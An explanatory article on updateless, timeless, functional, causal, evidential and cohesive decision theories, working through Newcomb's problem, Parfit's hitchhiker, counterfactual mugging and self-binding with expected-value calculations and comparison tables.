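# Updateless and timeless decision theory: why an agent would follow a standing policy, and what simulating itself has to do with it

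## What is the difference between choosing an act and choosing a policy?

Decision theory studies how an agent, which is anyone or anything that makes choices, ought to choose under uncertainty. Most decision theorists have the agent evaluate acts. She considers the options open to her now, given everything she has learned, and takes the best one. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, she instead evaluates policies, which are rules that assign an action to every observation she might make. She works out which policy would have been best to have from the start, then takes the action it assigns to her current situation. Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), from the same period, leads to many of the same choices, but its agent reaches them by treating her decision as the output of a computation that other parties may also be running.

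Usually the best act is the one that the best policy assigns, and it makes no difference which the agent looks for. The two can differ when other people respond to the policy itself. The UDT page on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this literature first appeared, gives an example. Alice warns Bob that if he steals from her she will hunt him down and beat him up, and Bob steals something small anyway. Taking revenge now would require effort and gain Alice nothing. But a policy of always retaliating may still require little effort overall, because if people seldom steal from someone who follows it, Alice seldom has to retaliate.

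### How to judge a policy

A policy covers situations the agent may never meet, so she needs probabilities to judge it by. Her prior is the set of probabilities she starts from, before the observations in question. The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together: a ticket with an even chance of paying $10 has an expected value of $5. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value by the prior, that is, as judged before the agent learns which situation she is in. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the calculation as

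EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where f is a policy, E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is the utility of that history (a number for how much the agent values it), and M(f, E) is the probability of the history if the agent implements f. The sum runs over all the histories. She finds the best f without looking at any observation. When an observation arrives, she looks up what f assigns to it and does that.

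### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers who evaluate acts fall mainly into two camps, which agree that an agent must consider how likely each outcome is if she performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates why with a student who reasons that he may as well not study, because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. The camps disagree about which links between act and outcome should count.

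In evidential decision theory (EDT), any link counts that makes the act evidence for the outcome:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) · U(A & S)

P(S | A) is the probability that the world is in state S given that the agent does A. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen.

In causal decision theory (CDT), only causal influence counts. The philosopher David Lewis's version from 1981 is

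EU(A) = Σ P(K) · U(A & K)

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. P(K) has no A in it. Whatever she cannot influence therefore keeps the same probability, whichever act she is considering.

The usual argument for CDT comes from cases such as the smoking lesion. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An EDT agent who would enjoy smoking abstains, because smoking would be bad news about whether it has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, because abstaining would not remove the lesion. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) write in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that this habit of "managing the news" has left many people dissatisfied with EDT, and that CDT is now the academic standard.

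### Newcomb's problem

The remaining cases all involve a predictor, a being that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. Much of the literature calls it Omega.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes and can take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque. A predictor, which has since left, put $1,000,000 in box B if it forecast that she would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that she would take both. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor's forecasts have been right 99% of the time.

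An EDT agent takes only box B, because that has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. A CDT agent starts from some probability p that box B is full, which nothing she does now can change. Taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so she takes both whatever p is, and most likely finds box B empty.

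She would have answered differently a week earlier. Yudkowsky (2010) pointed out in *Timeless Decision Theory* that if she can make an irrevocable resolution before the predictor examines her, the resolution is one of the causes of the prediction. At that point, the CDT agent also compares $990,000 with $11,000.

| Newcomb's problem | In front of the boxes | What she would have wanted settled beforehand |
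|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | Takes both boxes | Take one box |
| EDT agent | Takes one box | Take one box |

Opinion on the right choice remains split. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

If the test is winning money from predictors, EDT looks like the better guide, but it does no better than CDT in a case that goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He offers the only other driver a great reward for taking him home, payable on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he would not pay. The driver can tell, and leaves him there for the night.

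Later writers turned the driver into a predictor who rescues the agent only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 once they reach town. When they arrive, a CDT agent reasons that paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent can see that she has been rescued, so paying is no longer evidence about whether she will be. Either agent would lose $1,000 by paying and nothing by refusing, so both refuse. A good predictor would therefore have left both in the desert. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) lists the case as one where CDT and EDT both lose.

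Before the ride, paying is the better policy. If the driver is right 99% of the time and rescue is worth V dollars to the agent, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × (V − 1,000) and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × V. Paying is better whenever V is above roughly $1,010, and anyone who would otherwise die in the desert presumably values rescue at much more than that.

| Parfit's hitchhiker | In town, after the ride | What she would have wanted settled beforehand |
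|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | Refuses to pay | Pay the $1,000 |
| EDT agent | Refuses to pay | Pay the $1,000 |

The EDT agent's success in Newcomb's problem depended on her not knowing what was in box B. If she had looked inside, taking one box would have given her no new evidence about the million, and she would have taken both boxes.

### Counterfactual mugging

In the hitchhiker's case, the agent has already had her ride when she has to pay. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which she is asked to pay after receiving nothing. Omega, whose honesty and predictive skill are beyond doubt, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 if and only if it predicted that she would pay on tails.

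She can no longer gain anything by paying. Nesov stipulated that she will never meet Omega again, and that the coin falls the same way in practically every branch of the universe, so she cannot count on a luckier counterpart elsewhere. The first stipulation matters because even a CDT agent would pay if Omega kept returning, to improve her chances in later rounds, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. If the game happens only once, CDT and EDT agents both compare losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuse.

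Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with zero for a policy of refusing.

| Counterfactual mugging | After the coin has come up tails | What she would have wanted settled beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | Refuses to pay | Pay the $100 |
| EDT agent | Refuses to pay | Pay the $100 |

Paying is ex ante optimal only if the agent's prior makes beings like Omega likely enough. One reader of Nesov's post proposed a rival, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused Omega. If an agent knows beforehand that she will meet one of the two, refusing is the better policy when the chance of meeting No-mega is above about one in three.

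### When "beforehand" has to be

The right-hand columns of the tables leave out a condition on timing, which differs between the two theories. A CDT agent wants to commit to paying, or to taking one box, only if she can do so before the predictor examines her, because after that her decision can no longer influence the forecast. An EDT agent wants to commit at any time until she learns the fact that the forecast bears on, such as how the coin fell. Counterfactual mugging shows the difference most clearly, because the predictor examines the agent some time before she learns how the coin fell. The figures below are the expected gain from committing to pay rather than to refuse, for an Omega that makes no mistakes.

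| When the agent settles the matter | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before Omega examines her | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| After the examination, before she learns how the coin fell | −$50 | +$4,950 |
| After she learns that it fell tails | −$100 | −$100 |

In the middle row, the CDT agent reasons that Omega already has its information, so deciding to pay would cost her $100 with probability one half and could not make her more likely to receive the $10,000. The EDT agent still treats her decision as evidence of what Omega will predict. The LessWrong page acknowledges that this is an assumption, though it is a customary one in this problem.

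Soares and Fallenstein describe the same dependence on timing when an agent plays a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of herself. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A CDT programmer who can change the agent's code after the copying but before the game makes her defect, because the change affects only one player. A programmer who writes the code before the copying does better to make her cooperate, because both players will run that code.

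A CDT agent would not welcome every early commitment that goes with good news. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering her one binding commitment to take a single box and another not to smoke in the lesion case. She eagerly accepts the first, provided it takes effect before the prediction, because the prediction depends on what sort of agent she is. She rejects the second because no commitment of hers can affect whether she has the lesion.

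Decision theorists call an agent dynamically inconsistent if she would commit in advance to a different choice from the one she makes in the moment. In the familiar examples, how much she values things changes. She might want an early start in the evening, then prefer a few more minutes of sleep when the alarm rings. The agents in these three problems value money and rescue the same throughout. In Newcomb's problem, the CDT agent chooses differently because she can no longer affect what is in the boxes, even though she has learned nothing new about them. The EDT agent in the other two problems does so because her information has changed.

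### Where the problems came from

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. The dispute over it led Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis, among others, to develop CDT in the 1970s and early 1980s. Parfit published his desert story in 1984 as part of an argument about whether a theory of self-interest can defeat itself. The later work appeared mostly on LessWrong. The Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's post to 19 March 2009 and Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the first statement of what became UDT, to 13 August of that year. Dai wrote that he was attempting a synthesis because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT soon. Dai's version of counterfactual mugging swaps heads and tails from Nesov's, which can confuse anyone reading both posts. Yudkowsky's paper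 on TDT followed in 2010, and in February of that year Dai revised his theory so that the agent chose among policies rather than single actions. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares presented related ideas to an academic readership as functional decision theory (FDT).

### Two questions

CDT and EDT agents can both see the value of the ex ante optimal policy if asked early enough. They differ from UDT agents over whether that value gives an agent any reason to act once the time to commit has passed. Nesov's agent never had the chance to commit herself, because she first heard of the game after the coin had landed. Many causal decision theorists would tell her not to follow the policy now, since it looks best only from a standpoint she no longer occupies, and perhaps never did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box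 but still irrational to take one box. Parfit argued similarly on behalf of the self-interest theory that it can be rational to make oneself trustworthy but irrational to do what a trustworthy person then does.

Suppose Omega makes its prediction by running a detailed simulation of the agent hearing the request for $100. The simulated agent has the same memories and evidence as the real one, so an agent who hears the request cannot be sure which of them she is. If she is the simulation, her answer helps cause the payment of $10,000, which a CDT agent can accept as a reason to pay the $100. According to the LessWrong page, this kind of reasoning can lead CDT and EDT agents to the same conclusion as UDT agents. It is less clear how far the reasoning extends, since Parfit's driver needed only to notice a blush or a tone of voice, not to simulate the hitchhiker.

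## How do timeless and updateless theories work out what to do?

If a driver can tell from a hitchhiker's blush that she will not pay, he has learned something about how she makes decisions. His forecast and her later choice depend on the same reasoning, although her choice comes too late to affect his forecast. TDT accounts for this link, while CDT does not. UDT also has the agent compare her options without first discarding the possibilities that her observations have ruled out.

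### A causal graph with a calculation in it

TDT builds on causal graphs, diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out the standard rules for reasoning with them. According to one rule, if you know all the causes of two events and neither affects the other, learning about one gives you no more information about the other.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives a case where this rule fails. Two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, are about to multiply 123 by 456. You know the exact physical state of each, but you have not done the multiplication. By the rule, you should treat the two displays as independent. Yet if you hear that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too.

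You didn't know the result of the calculation, and both displays depend on it. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the graph for that result, with an arrow to each display. The node otherwise behaves like an ordinary cause. If two slightly unreliable calculators showed 56,088 and a third showed 56,086, you would take the displays as evidence about the true product and guess that the third was wrong. This uncertainty about what follows from things you already know is called logical uncertainty.

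An agent's decision is also the result of a calculation, since she has to work out which option comes out best given her beliefs and preferences. In the graph that Yudkowsky draws for Newcomb's problem, a node for this result has arrows along two routes:

- result of her computation → predictor's forecast → contents of box B → payoff
- result of her computation → her act → payoff

To find the consequences of an option, a CDT agent imagines something reaching into the graph and setting her act, while everything that does not lie downstream of the act stays as it was. The forecast is not downstream of the act, so it stays put. A TDT agent imagines setting the node for the computation instead, and this changes the forecast along with the act. She chooses the action A that maximises

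Σ U(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | the rest of what she knows)

where O is an outcome, U(O) is its utility, and the symbol □→ stands for "if this were so, that would follow".

In Newcomb's problem, setting the node to "one box" makes box B very likely to be full, and setting the node to "both boxes" makes box B very likely to be empty. She therefore calculates the same expected values as the EDT agent and takes one box.

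The two agents choose differently in the smoking lesion problem. The lesion is upstream of the smoker's decision, so setting the node doesn't change the lesion's probability, and a TDT agent who enjoys smoking smokes. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a LessWrong discussion of the theory, adds that she already knows the starting conditions of her own computation, including how much she likes cigarettes. Her decision therefore gives her no further evidence about the lesion. (The theory was not formulated for agents who cannot observe their own preferences.) When she plays a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of herself, a single node determines both players' moves, so she cooperates.

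### Why a TDT agent pays the driver and refuses Omega

Unlike an EDT agent, a TDT agent pays the driver once she reaches town. In her graph, the result of her computation leads to the driver's forecast, which leads to the ride. When she considers setting that result to "refuse", she recalculates everything downstream of it, including the ride she remembers. She therefore compares being rescued and paying $1,000 with being left in the desert.

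The same procedure gives a different answer in counterfactual mugging. The agent's decision has no effect on how the coin lands. She sees that it has come up tails, gives heads a probability of zero, and only then considers how to set the node. Setting it to "pay" would change Omega's forecast to "pay" as well, but Omega hands over the $10,000 only on heads, which she has already ruled out. Paying would only lose her $100, so she refuses.

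Yudkowsky knew about this gap. His *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* says that some problems remain open for TDT and that Nesov and Dai may have solved one of them with their updateless theory.

### Dai's first version of UDT

*Towards a New Decision Theory* asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm can access its own source code, S, and an input string, X, that records all its memories and sensory data. It has to return an output string, Y, which is its decision. Dai asks what follows if S returns Y on input X rather than some other string, Z.

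Some consequences of S returning Y on input X are purely mathematical. Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X will receive Y and continue from there. If another program calls a different subroutine that always gives the same answer as S, the choice of Y also determines what that program does. Dai includes the physical world by treating it as one large program that calls S wherever the agent makes a decision. If a predictor works by running the agent's code, the world-program calls S there too.

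The agent may not know which program describes her world, so Dai gives her a list of programs she cares about, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over the ways they might all run. If her preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, this reduces to the more familiar setup of a probability for each program and a utility for each way it might run. When she receives X, she proceeds as follows.

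1. She takes a candidate output Y.
2. She estimates how the programs on her list would run if S returned Y on input X. Dai assigns this job to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, which gives a probability P_Y(E) to each combination E of execution histories.
3. She adds up Σ P_Y(E) · U(E) over all the combinations, which gives the expected utility of Y.
4. She does the same for the other candidates, and returns the one with the highest total.

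X enters the calculation only because she is choosing what S returns when it receives X. She never uses X as evidence to rule out the programs in which she would not have received it.

Dai pointed out two large gaps in the procedure. It lacks a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that the agent has not yet proved or refuted, and a way to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He described the expected-utility sum as a placeholder until someone solves the first problem.

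### Running the counterfactual mugging program

Dai's program has heads and tails swapped, so Omega asks for the money on heads. The agent starts with a balance of $100. If the coin comes up heads, the world-program runs S on the input "heads" and deducts $100 if S returns "give $100". If the coin comes up tails, the program runs Omega's prediction routine to forecast what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the forecast is that she would pay. For a routine that makes no mistakes, the balances are:

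| What S returns on "heads" | Final balance if heads | Final balance if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Suppose the agent has just received the input "heads". The row she chooses determines her balance in both columns. Paying gives her $4,950 more on average, just as it did before the toss, so she pays. A TDT agent with the same input would delete the tails column before comparing the rows, and would then be choosing between a balance of $0 and one of $100.

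Omega can also be a fairly poor predictor. Dai required only that paying make Omega sufficiently more likely to forecast payment. At these stakes, each percentage point of difference is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50, and paying costs 0.5 × $100 = $50. She should therefore pay if the probability that Omega forecasts payment is more than one percentage point higher for someone who pays than for someone who refuses.

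*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) compares this reasoning to utilitarianism applied to one's possible selves. The self who sees heads gives up a little because doing so makes the total across both selves much higher.

### How an agent who never updates can still learn

Dai included an example to show that a UDT agent uses her observations when choosing what to do, though it may look as if she ignores them. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. The agent draws them one at a time without replacement, and before each draw she states a probability that the ball will be red. Her score for the draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that appears. The score is 0 if she gave that colour a probability of 1, −1 if she gave it one half, and lower still if she gave it less than one half.

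A policy here is a function from the colours drawn so far to a prediction for the next ball. She wants the function with the best average score over every order in which the balls might come out. Take the history "red, red". The world-program calls S with this history only on those orders that begin with two reds, and on three eighths of them the next ball is red as well. If she predicts p, her average score for that draw is

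(3/8) · log₂ p + (5/8) · log₂(1 − p)

which is highest when p is 3/8. An agent who had updated on the first two draws would also say 3/8, since three of the eight remaining balls are red.

In the sample run that Dai printed, the balls came out red, red, white, white, red, red, red and then three whites. The predictions started at 5/10, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7 and fell to zero once the reds had run out, and the total score was about −7.98. The best policy gets this total whatever the order, because there are 252 equally likely orders of the colours and the probabilities it gives to the colours that appear always multiply to 1/252. A policy that ignored the draws and predicted one half every time would score −10.

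So the observations do their work inside the policy, by determining which entry the agent looks up. A short formula shows when the entry will match what an updating agent would do. Let o be an observation and a an action she might take on making it, with the rest of her policy held fixed. Her expected utility by the prior is

P(o) · E(u | o, a) + P(not o) · E(u | not o)

In the urn example, the action a affects only the term E(u | o, a). What she would say after "red, red" doesn't affect how likely that history is, or her score when the balls come out differently. So the action that is best according to the prior is also best after updating.

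In Parfit's hitchhiker, a affects P(o), because an agent who would refuse to pay in town seldom gets there. In counterfactual mugging, a affects the last term, because what the agent would do if the coin landed one way determines what she receives if it lands the other. An agent who updates on o before choosing leaves both effects out of the calculation. The effects are usually zero, for example when nobody is predicting what she would have done, so in ordinary life a UDT agent would behave much like anyone else who learns from evidence.

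### From single actions to whole policies

Dai's theory of 2009, now called UDT 1.0, has the agent choose her response to one observation at a time. Demski and colleagues write it as

π\*(o) = argmax over a of E_p(u | π\*(o) = a)

Here π\* is the agent's policy, p is her prior, u is her utility, and "argmax over a" means the available action that makes the expression largest. An EDT agent would use the same formula but also condition on o.

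The weakness of this rule appears when an agent has to coordinate with herself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter offers an agent a red button and a green button. After she presses one, the experimenter erases her memory of it, tells her that this is her second turn, and asks her to choose again. She gets $10 if she presses green both times, $5 if she presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. She knows these payoffs each time she chooses.

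Pressing green twice is best. But the UDT 1.0 agent is choosing only what to do when told that it is her second turn, and she has to estimate what she does on the first. Suppose she thinks her other instance presses red with probability q, regardless of what she does now. Then red is worth $5 × q and green is worth $10 × (1 − q), so red is better whenever q is above 2/3. If q is 0.8, red is worth $4 and green is worth $2. If her other instance is equally pessimistic, both press red, as each thought likely, and they get $5.

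In 2010 Dai changed the rule so that the agent chooses the whole policy at once:

π\* = argmax over π of E_p(u | π\* = π)

This is UDT 1.1. The agent with the buttons now compares four policies. Green on both turns is worth $10, red on both is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. She therefore presses green each time, regardless of what she thinks the other instance would probably have done.

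The difficulty arises only because the experimenter tells her which turn it is. If the two turns had looked exactly alike, they would have counted as a single observation with a single response, and the UDT 1.0 agent would have pressed green too.

In Dai's example, two copies of an agent, labelled 1 and 2, each choose A or B without communicating, and each receives $10 if their choices differ. Neither letter is better in itself, so copy 1 has no reason to prefer one unless it has a view about what copy 2 will choose. Under UDT 1.1, both copies run the same calculation over policies and break the tie in the same way. They might both settle on "A if you are copy 1, B if you are copy 2", in which case copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

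Some LessWrong readers replied that UDT 1.0 can handle this case too, if the agent's mathematical intuition already leads it to expect copy 2 to say B. Such an agent would succeed, but UDT 1.0 gives it no way to arrive at that expectation, and an agent that expected copy 2 to say A would be following the formula just as closely. The reply therefore mostly moves the problem to another part of the theory.

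UDT 1.1 is much harder to carry out. An agent who must answer yes or no to each of twenty possible observations has 2²⁰ policies to compare, more than a million. Demski and colleagues consider it infeasible to build a powerful agent that selects every response in one computation, because a realistic agent has to think afresh when a situation arises. They therefore think UDT 1.0 is more promising to study, but this requires them to assume that the agent faces no coordination problems like the one with the buttons.

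### Functional decision theory and Dai's reservation

Soares and Fallenstein treat policy selection and logical counterfactuals as separate insights. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if a computation had returned a different output. TDT uses logical counterfactuals but does not select policies. FDT combines them. An FDT agent asks which output of her own decision function would lead to the best outcome, and she considers each output by setting a node in a graph, as under TDT. She does not update on her observation first, so she pays Omega in counterfactual mugging. In the form its authors prefer, she also chooses a whole policy, as under UDT 1.1.

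FDT and UDT 1.1 therefore recommend the same choice in all the cases described so far, but they differ in how the agent works out what would follow from an output. FDT's method can require her to reason from a mathematical falsehood. Suppose her decision function in fact returns "both boxes". It is a fixed mathematical function, so "this function returns 'one box'" is false in the way that "123 × 456 = 56,089" is false. To evaluate one-boxing, she has to suppose that this false statement is true and work out what else would be different. If 123 × 456 were 56,089, then presumably 456 × 123 would be too, but it is hard to say whether 124 × 456 would also change.

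Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossible. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to compute the probability of an outcome under a counterpossible supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is the theory's main open question.

The gap is easy to miss in Newcomb's problem, because anyone drawing the graph can stipulate an arrow from the agent's computation to the forecast. It is harder to know what to draw for Parfit's driver, who reads faces and has never seen the hitchhiker's reasoning set out. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists such cases among those TDT does not yet cover, including computations that are only loosely correlated and computations that reason about others without simulating them exactly.

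According to Soares, Dai does not endorse FDT's use of causal graphs here. Dai would prefer an agent who assigns probabilities to mathematical facts, including facts about what she herself will return, and who conditions on each possible output as an EDT agent conditions on an act. To deal with the driver, she would need only estimates of how likely he is to trust her given that she returns "pay" and given that she returns "refuse", so nobody would have to specify a causal graph.

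The smoking lesion shows how this could go wrong, because conditioning picks up every correlation, including those an agent would be foolish to act on. A graph excludes the unwanted correlations by leaving out their arrows, whereas Dai's agent needs probabilities that already exclude them. She must also remain uncertain about her own output while deliberating, since she cannot condition on returning "pay" once she has proved that she will refuse. Both approaches still need a satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty.

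### Cohesive decision theory and policy-based CDT

Schwarz wonders why FDT needs mathematical falsehoods at all. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses one box in this problem. Some possible agents are of that kind, so the supposition is an ordinary one that might have been true. A theory built on suppositions much like this had already appeared in academic philosophy. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, has the agent evaluate comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face. A decision problem, in his sense, consists of her beliefs at the time, her utilities and the acts available to her. The value of a strategy CS is its cohesive expected utility:

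CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w. The terms ic and iu stand for the agent's initial credences (degrees of belief) and initial utilities, so what she has learned since does not affect how she ranks strategies. It does affect which act the best strategy assigns to her now, because her current beliefs are part of the decision problem she faces. Meacham calls the rule of acting on the best strategy cohesive decision theory. He discusses several candidates for the initial credences, such as those an agent ought to have if she had no evidence.

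The colon in ic(w : CS) is a placeholder that can be filled in two ways. If the agent uses her initial credence in w conditional on following the strategy, she gets a cohesive version of EDT, which closely resembles UDT 1.1. Meacham applies it to Gibbard and Harper's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. An ordinary EDT agent sees what is in them and takes both, so the predictor has nearly always left her only the thousand. A cohesive EDT agent takes one box whatever she sees, and usually finds the million in it.

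The other way, policy-based CDT, is to rank policies only by what following them would cause, judged from the agent's initial standpoint. A policy-based CDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examines her during her lifetime, because the policy she has from the start helps cause the forecast. Meacham also considers a predictor who makes the forecast before the agent is born. A policy-based CDT agent would then commit to taking both boxes, even if she could bind herself at the very beginning, because none of her policies can causally influence the forecast. UDT and FDT agents still take one box, because the forecast depends on the output of their decision algorithm regardless of when the forecast is made.

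The table compares the theories on this version of Newcomb's problem and on a counterfactual mugging in which Omega examines the agent during her lifetime, before it tosses the coin.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem, with the forecast before her birth | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Refuses |
| EDT | One box | Refuses |
| TDT | One box | Refuses |
| UDT and FDT | One box | Pays |
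| Cohesive EDT | One box | Pays |
| Policy-based CDT | Both boxes | Pays |

Being updateless is thus separate from having a view about predictors. Ordinary CDT and policy-based CDT agree that an agent can't influence a forecast made before her birth, but they disagree about whether she should pay Omega. An agent can accept the case for policies while rejecting everything Yudkowsky and Dai say about computations.

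Meacham acknowledges that choosing by strategy also has odd results. In one example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Under ordinary EDT, she should stay at home. Under cohesive decision theory, she should go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, and this theory evaluates each strategy on the assumption that she will follow it throughout. By contrast, the UDT 1.0 agent with the buttons treated her other instance's behaviour as something to predict, and pressed red because she expected that instance to press red.

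The better assumption for an agent depends on whether her other decisions will result from the calculation she is doing now. Both button presses result from the same calculation, so she loses $5 if she treats the first press as just a fact about the world. The alcoholic has good reason to think that her decision at the bar won't result from her current calculation. She would do better to treat her craving as part of the world, like the bar's opening hours, and choose the best policy that remains.

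## Does an agent need to bind itself in advance?

The alcoholic can also deal with her craving by making sure beforehand that she won't drink. She might leave her money at home, or promise a friend a large sum if she gives in. Binding means doing something now that removes a later option or attaches a penalty to it. People usually bind themselves because they expect to want the wrong thing, as Ulysses did before he sailed past the Sirens. CDT and EDT agents would sometimes pay to bind themselves even when they expect to want the same things later and to reason without error.

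### Satan's apple

An agent can need to bind itself even when no predictor is involved. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes in an hour. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to her, the second is a quarter and worth 1/4, and so on, while expulsion is worth -10.

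Eve first decides whether to take piece one. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have a little more apple. If she is going to take only finitely many, one more can't get her expelled. She is better off with the piece in both cases, so she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she eats the whole apple and is expelled, for a utility of 1 − 10 = −9. If she had stopped after ten pieces, she would have had 1,023/1,024 of the apple and stayed in the Garden.

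Eve's reasoning assumes that her choice about one piece won't influence her choices about the rest. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that, on this assumption, CDT requires her to take every piece and she makes no mistake in doing so. They compare her to an endless row of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece in Eve's interests. No adviser can change what the others do, so each does best to take the piece. Resolving at the start to stop after a million pieces wouldn't help Eve, because at the next piece she could reconsider and would have a reason to. She needs to bind herself very securely, because even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of slipping at each later offer would make her certain to take infinitely many pieces.

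Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rational agents should welcome the ability to bind themselves, and that an agent who does badly without it is not irrational. Meacham rejects this defence, arguing that Eve faces a different decision problem once she can bind herself. Her success there no more excuses a theory's bad advice in the original problem than the fact that she would also succeed if she were omniscient. He grants that a theory can't be faulted for a bad result that every theory would produce. But cohesive decision theory, on which an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do, allows Eve to stop in time without any binding.

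Meacham also separates two things that binding might mean. An agent might have an extra option, such as a lock or a contract, or she might have the willpower to carry out whatever she plans. Willpower makes no difference to an agent who always follows CDT. If she plans to do what CDT will recommend at each step, she would have done it anyway, and if she plans anything else, carrying out the plan means ceasing to follow CDT. (Some philosophers think she should carry it out all the same, a view they call resolute choice.)

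### What binding is worth

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay up to $979,000 to bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction, because doing so raises her expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000.

EDT agents would also pay to bind themselves in other cases. Meacham describes one that Arntzenius devised, in which the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she is going to win it. An EDT agent bets on the Red Sox whichever prediction she hears, because she would rather win $2 than $1 and rather lose $1 than $2. Over ten games, she can expect to lose $7. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, because nothing it tells her bears on which team will win, so she bets on the Yankees and can expect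 to gain $7. An EDT agent would therefore pay up to $14 beforehand to bind herself to betting on the Yankees.

Binding can also leave an agent worse off. In a case from Schwarz, an agent can go through a left-hand door to a box containing $7, or through a right-hand door to a black box and a white box, of which she may take one. Based on a prediction of the agent's choice, a psychologist has put $10 in one of these two boxes, but the agent has no idea which. If she binds herself in advance to take a particular one of them, she can expect $5 on average, so the best complete plan is to go left for $7. But if she goes right without having settled on a box, she will probably take the one the psychologist predicted and find $10, so she does better not to bind herself.

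### The CDT agent who commits on Tuesday

Suppose that on Tuesday a CDT agent can fix, without penalty, how she will respond to every predictor she ever meets. On Friday, two predictors will each offer her a pair of Newcomb boxes. One scanned her brain on Monday, and the other will scan it on Wednesday. Each predicts her choice on Friday with 99% accuracy.

Wednesday's scan will detect whatever she decides on Tuesday, so she commits to taking only box B from the Wednesday predictor, which causes it to fill that box. Monday's scan is already over, so nothing she does on Tuesday can change what is in the Monday predictor's box B. However likely she thinks it is that this box is full, committing to leave the other box behind would lose her $1,000, so she commits to taking both. She may realise that the predictor foresaw this on Monday and left box B empty, but she can no longer influence that.

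The table shows what an onlooker who knows how accurate the predictors are would expect each agent to win.

| | Predictor that scanned on Monday | Predictor that scans on Wednesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent who cannot bind herself | Both boxes, $11,000 | Both boxes, $11,000 | $22,000 |
| CDT agent who binds herself on Tuesday | Both boxes, $11,000 | One box, $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| UDT agent | One box, $990,000 | One box, $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

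LessWrong writers call the agent in the middle row "Son of CDT". She gains a great deal from Tuesday's commitment but does not become a UDT agent. On Friday she treats two identical pairs of boxes differently because of the dates of the scans.

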